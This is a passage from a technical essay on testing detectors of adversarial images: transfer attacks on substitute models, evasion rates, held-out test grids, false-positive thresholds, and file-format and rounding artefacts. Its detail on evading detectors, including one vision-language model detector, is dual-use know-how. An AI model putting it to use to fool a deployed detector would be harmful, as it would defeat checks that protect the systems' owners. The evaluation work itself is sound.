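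Real attackers may not have the defender's model, so Carlini and Wagner also tested an attack without it. They split the MNIST training data in half. The defender trained on one half, and the attacker used the other to train a copy of the model and create adversarial images against it. Without a detector, 98% of these images fooled the defender's model, at an average distortion of 5.1. With adversarial retraining, 98% still succeeded, at an average distortion of 5.3.

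Hiding the model multiplied the distortion an attacker needed by about two and a half, from 2.05 with full access to the unprotected model, while the detector added 4%. The altered digits were probably visible, since people began to notice changes at about 3.8. Photographs offer less protection of this kind. Carlini and Wagner estimate that adversarial images need about four times the usual distortion, or roughly three brightness levels per value, to transfer between CIFAR-10 networks.

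In one test of Metzen and colleagues' side network, the attacker had access to the classifier but not the detector. Images made to fool a copy of the detector evaded the real one 84% of the time, and 98% of the time with 28% more distortion. For kernel density, a copy built from 5% of the training data was enough, with no extra distortion. But these attackers had data from the same source as the defender. An attacker who has to guess what a company's private training images look like might do considerably worse.

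Limiting the number of queries doesn't stop attacks prepared on a copy, because the attacker needn't send anything to the protected system until the image is ready. It is more useful against attackers who have no copy and must search by trial and error. Limits also matter if prepared images usually fail. If one in five gets through and attempts are independent, ten attempts give the attacker an 89% chance of at least one success. An owner who closes an account at the first flagged image would reduce this to 20% per account, but false alarms would close honest users' accounts too. With a false-positive rate of 5%, an honest user who uploads 20 ordinary photographs has a 64% chance of losing the account.

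The case for randomisation is better supported, because dropout increased the distortion an attack needed on CIFAR-10 by more than any other detector in the 2017 study. But randomisation may add little once the model is secret. On MNIST, images prepared on a separate copy of the dropout detector fooled the real one 98% of the time at a distortion of 4.23, less than the 5.1 needed to transfer between unprotected models. (The attacks weren't identical, so this doesn't show that the detector made the attack easier.) An image that works for every random choice already has to be robust enough to work on an unfamiliar network, so the obstacles created by randomisation and secrecy overlap.

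A detector can still be worth having against attackers who run a standard attack without considering the defence. Dropout caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of it, and the honeypot detector was almost perfect against FGSM. A detector's value in this setting depends on how many attackers are like that and how many clean images the owner can tolerate rejecting. Informed attacks need little computing power. On one graphics processor, the attacks by Bryniarski and colleagues took a few minutes for CIFAR-10 and a few hours for ImageNet. An attacker who has the model can reuse their published code, so lack of access will probably hinder attackers for longer than lack of skill.

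## What must a test show before a detector counts as general?

Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 study with five recommendations for researchers who propose a defence, and noted that most of the papers they had examined followed none of them. Researchers should test against a strong iterative attack, because detecting FGSM or JSMA alone proves little. They should show that an attacker who knows about the detector still fails. They should report true-positive and false-positive rates, including at least the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is 1%. They should test on more than MNIST. They should also release their code, which Carlini and Wagner could not obtain for seven of the ten detectors, even after asking.

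A claim that a detector is general needs evidence of whether it still works on an unfamiliar family of attacks, on larger images than before and with a replacement classifier, including when several of these change at once. None of the recommendations above covers these tests.

### A grid of tests

A designer can organize the tests by image size, attack family, protected classifier and the attacker's knowledge of the detector. Four sizes, five attack families and four classifiers make 80 combinations for each level of attacker knowledge. If the designer sets aside one size, two attack families and one classifier before building the detector, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations remain for training and tuning, and the other 53 are for testing.

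The test designer has to exclude whole rows and columns of the grid of attacks and models from training, not just single cells. If only the combination of DeepFool and a transformer were excluded, the detector could still train on DeepFool images made with a ResNet and on PGD images made with the transformer. A good result would then show only that the detector can handle a new combination of a familiar attack and a familiar model.

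Of the 53 test combinations, 36 have one new element (the image size, attack or classifier), 15 have two and only 2 have all three. The 36 help identify which change causes a failure, and the 2 test the full claim that the detector is general. Because two combinations are so few, the designer should repeat the exercise with other sizes, attacks and classifiers held out, and report the worst result as well as the average.

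| Kept out of training and tuning | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller budget for a familiar attack | Detection of fainter versions of that attack | Other attacks |
| One attack family | Detection of a new algorithm that makes a similar kind of change | Other kinds of change, such as a few conspicuous pixels |
| Every attack under one norm | Detection of one new kind of change | Kinds of change that nobody tested |
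| A classifier of the same design, trained afresh | Reuse after routine retraining | Reuse after a change of design |
| A classifier of a different design | Reuse with that design | Reuse with less similar designs |
| One image size | Use at that size without refitting | Sizes well outside the tested range |
| An informed attacker | Resistance to the attacks tried, within the stated budget | Better attacks and larger budgets |

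Each cell should contain two scores, one for the unchanged detector and one for a detector refitted to the new conditions. If only the refitted detector works, the attack leaves detectable evidence but the original detector tests for the wrong thing. If neither works, there may be little evidence to find, or the refitting may have gone badly.

Some cells do not need a test against every kind of attacker. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a zero-knowledge attack gets past a detector, better-informed attackers can use the same attack. They also reason that if an attacker with full knowledge fails, one with limited knowledge must fail too. The second inference holds only if the full-knowledge attack was a good one. An attack that follows useless gradients can fail where images prepared on a substitute model would succeed, so the limited-knowledge test is still worth running.

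A supposedly unseen attack can also influence a detector's design through tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector for a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. SAEgis counts how many attack-related internal features an image activates. In one set of tests, its designers selected those features with an older attack and tested the detector on two newer ones. But they had already used one of the newer attacks, FOA-Attack, to choose which layer to read and how many features to count. The chosen layer then did much worse on the newer attacks. They report that an earlier layer held up well, but an owner facing an unknown attack would not have known to switch to it.

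### Changing one thing at a time

Moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet usually changes the classes and the network as well as the image size, so if detection gets worse, any of the three could be the cause.

A better series of tests would start with photographs from ten ImageNet classes, shrink each one to 32, 64, 128 and 224 pixels a side, and train a classifier of the same design at each size. A second series would keep the images at 224 pixels and increase the number of classes from ten to a hundred and then a thousand. A third would keep that size, return to ten classes, and change only the network.

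Even the first series changes more than the number of pixels, because shrinking a photograph by averaging also removes noise. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, averaging 7 × 7 blocks reduces its typical size by a factor of seven. The cleaner small images may help a detector that looks for faint noise. For detectors that read only pixels, the designer can also test them on 32-pixel patches cut from attacked 224-pixel photographs. The patches have the same camera noise and perturbation per pixel as the full image, so any drop in detection comes from having fewer pixels to examine.

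As images get larger, a fixed L∞ budget gives the attacker more power, while a fixed L2 budget allows a smaller average change per pixel value. The designer should therefore test several budgets at each image size, including the smallest that reliably fools the classifier.

### Thresholds and error rates

The designer should fix the threshold using clean images alone, before running any attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, reserved 15% of their labelled training images for this. Their detector is a second network, called a verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on attacks aimed at both networks. It flags an image when it assigns too little probability to the label the classifier chose. They set a separate threshold for each label, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%, and measured rates between 5.1% and 5.6% on new clean images.

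They also counted only attacks that produced the intended wrong label and checked that every altered image stayed within its budget. The next table gives some of their results against attackers who knew about the verifier. Its last two columns show the share of attacks caught at each false-positive rate.

| Images and attack | ROC-AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
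|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 79.1% | 21.5% | 38.8% |
| STL-10, PGD | 79.9% | 29.0% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner L2 | 64.5% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner L2 | 71.5% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| STL-10, Carlini-Wagner L2 | 87.9% | 47.2% | 62.0% |

A detector that flagged images at random would catch 1% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 5% at a 5% rate. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on SVHN, the verifier has an AUC of 71.5%, but it is barely better than chance at the 1% rate and worse than chance at the 5% rate.

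Disagreement on clean images is probably part of the reason. On CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled 93.4% of clean test images correctly and the verifier 85.7%, so the two networks disagreed on at least 7.7% of them. A threshold that rejects only 5% of clean images has to accept some of those disagreements, and also accepts adversarial images that cause a similar disagreement.

The far better result on STL-10 may have more to do with the limit on the attack than with the verifier. The L2 limit was 3.0 on all three datasets. On 32-pixel images, that allows an average change of about 14 brightness levels per value, whereas the verifier had trained on changes of at most 8. STL-10 photographs are 96 pixels a side, and at that size the same limit allows an average change of fewer than 5 levels, which gives an informed attacker less room to evade the detector. The verifier took about four times as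 long per image on STL-10, which suggests that the photographs kept their original size.

On CIFAR-10, the verifier performed almost the same against two attacks it hadn't trained on as it did against PGD, with AUCs of 79.1% and 79.2%. One was a self-adjusting version of PGD, and the other refined AutoAttack images with PGD. Both are similar to the training attack, so the Carlini-Wagner results are a much better test of whether the verifier generalises.

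Accuracy alone is even less informative than AUC. Carlini and Wagner note that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never rejected a clean image, or useless if it rejected many. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains small classifiers on 51 image statistics and reports accuracies between 86.17% and 99.6% in tests across attacks. On equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, 86% accuracy could mean that a detector catches every attack but rejects 28% of clean images, or that it catches 72% of attacks with no false alarms.

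### How many alarms are real?

Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial, and a detector catches 98% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 98 true alarms and 999 false ones (1% of the 99,900 clean images), so only about one alarm in eleven is real.

A false-positive rate of 0.3% would produce about 300 false alarms, and one alarm in four would be true. Raising the detection rate from 98% to 100% would add only two true alarms.

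In general, if a share π of images is adversarial, T is the true-positive rate and F is the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

In this example, F would have to be about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. A rate of 1% is a convenient standard for comparing papers, but it may be much too high for a system that screens many images.

Low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. If a detector flags none of n clean images, its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, so a claim of 0.1% requires around 3,000 clean images with no false alarms. SAEgis set its threshold on 100 clean images with a target of 2%, so the two or three most unusual images determined it. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.6% and 7%.

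### Learning the wrong difference

A detector can learn differences in file format, which are easy to overlook, instead of signs of an attack. Photographs in ImageNet are JPEG files, a format that divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and discards fine detail in each. An attack program may keep its output in memory or save it in a format that discards nothing, so a detector might learn to tell attacked images from the originals by how the files were made.

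The clean images should go through every step that the adversarial ones do, including loading, resizing and saving, with the perturbation set to zero. If the detector flags these images more often than untouched ones, it is reacting to the processing. Saving only the adversarial images as JPEGs again doesn't solve this problem, because the second compression can leave its own traces.

Rounding can create a similar difference, and it can also erase an attack. Suppose that an attack changes an ImageNet photograph by an L2 distance of 0.21. The photograph has 150,528 values on a 0-to-1 scale, so the average change (the root mean square) is

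0.21 / √150,528 ≈ 0.00054

or about 0.14 of a brightness level. Image files store only whole levels, so if the attack moved every value by 0.14, saving the image would restore the original exactly. A less even perturbation might partly survive, because a value that moves by more than half a level rounds to a new one. But an L2 distance of 0.21 is enough to do this to at most about 11,500 values, or 8% of the total.

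This calculation depends on how a paper defines L2 distance, since some papers average over the values or use the 0-to-255 scale. If 0.21 were an average change per value on the 0-to-1 scale, it would amount to 54 brightness levels, which anyone could see. The problem also occurs in real tests. In the *Feature Squeezing* tests on ImageNet, DeepFool and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner changed photographs by an average L2 distance of 0.7 to 1.0, or about half to two thirds of a brightness level per value.

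Researchers should save and reload each image before checking whether the attack worked. Otherwise, they may count attacks that can't exist as image files, or train a detector that detects only fractional brightness levels. Such a detector would be nearly perfect in the laboratory but useless on uploaded files.

Low-quality compression can cause a detector to flag an image that nobody has attacked. Lu and colleagues built SceneProof, a system that judges whether a photograph and its depth map, a record of how far away each point is, show a real scene. Their adversarial-example detectors flagged 82% of pairs saved as low-quality JPEGs and 63% of pairs that had lost detail through shrinking and enlargement, compared with 13% to 19% of ordinary pairs. SceneProof was supposed to reject the damaged pairs, so flagging them counted as correct. In a detector that screens ordinary uploads, the same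 behaviour would cause many false alarms.

One possible remedy is to train on images of varying quality, as *Detecting High-Resolution Adversarial Images with Few-Shot Deep Learning* does with JPEG errors and varying compression. The test set still needs clean images with several levels of compression, blur and random noise, with a separate false-positive rate for each. Some of the noise should have the same L2 or L∞ size as the attack. The detector in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* scored 98% on random noise, which shows why this comparison is needed. If a detector flags random noise as often as an attack of equal size, it is probably detecting noise in general.

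Counting failed attacks can make a detector look better than it is. An attack might alter 100 images but change the classifier's label on only 40. If the detector flags 30 of those 40 and 57 of the other 60, its designer could report a detection rate of 87%, although it caught only 75% of the images that fooled the classifier. Images that the classifier mislabelled before the attack cause a similar problem, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far excluded them.

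A paper can also report the share of attempted attacks that both escape detection and fool the classifier. In Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge test of Grosse and colleagues' detector on MNIST, 1.5% of the adversarial images escaped detection, but the classifier labelled half of those correctly, so only about 0.75% of the images did both.

### Shared benchmarks and recent tests

A shared benchmark would save each designer from building the whole grid of image sizes, attacks and models. *RAID* (2025) does something similar for detectors of AI-generated pictures, providing adversarial images to test them. It tried attacks made against one detector on six others and found that success depended largely on whether the detectors had similar architectures. A benchmark for adversarial-example detectors should therefore hold out whole families of networks, because a new ResNet may be an easy test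 for a detector already trained on several.

AutoAdvExBench, which tests whether AI agents can break published defences, supplies a correct working version of each defence along with its code. It also fixes the L∞ budget in advance, at 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting results for every defence, not just an average. A detector benchmark could adopt all of this, but it would also need smaller budgets, because 8/255 gives an attacker much more power on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

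A fixed collection of adversarial images can't replace the tests against informed attackers, which need a new attack on each detector.

GraphRectify comes closer than most recent work to testing every combination of conditions. Vashagh and Razavi-Far varied the dataset, the change of classifier, the amount of training data and the attack, and ran each combination with three random seeds. This gave 540 results for each method, but all used 32-pixel images, and the main score is ROC-AUC.

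The table below compares the main tests of six detectors. Only Li and colleagues kept a fitted detector completely unchanged when they replaced the classifier. Only the two newest detectors were tested against informed attackers throughout. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested both small and large images, but refitted their detector to each dataset.

| Detector | Images | Attacks | Protected model | Attacker in the main tests |
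|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | ImageNet | Trained on two settings of one attack, tested on others | Replaced, with the detector unchanged | Unaware of the detector, with one further test of an informed attacker |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 32 pixels a side | Trained on one setting at a time, tested on eleven | Several, with a new detector for each | Unaware |
| Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024 | CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | Trained on clean images, tested on seven attacks under one norm | Six, with a new detector for each | Unaware |
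| SAEgis, 2026 | Photographs and medical images | Two newer attacks, one of which had influenced the design | One vision-language model | Unaware |
| GraphRectify, 2026 | 32 pixels a side | Trained on PGD, tested on four attacks | Replaced, with the detector partly retrained | Informed |
| *Learning to Verify*, 2026 | Three sets of small images | Trained on PGD, tested on two close relatives and an L2 attack | Two, with a new verifier for each | Informed |
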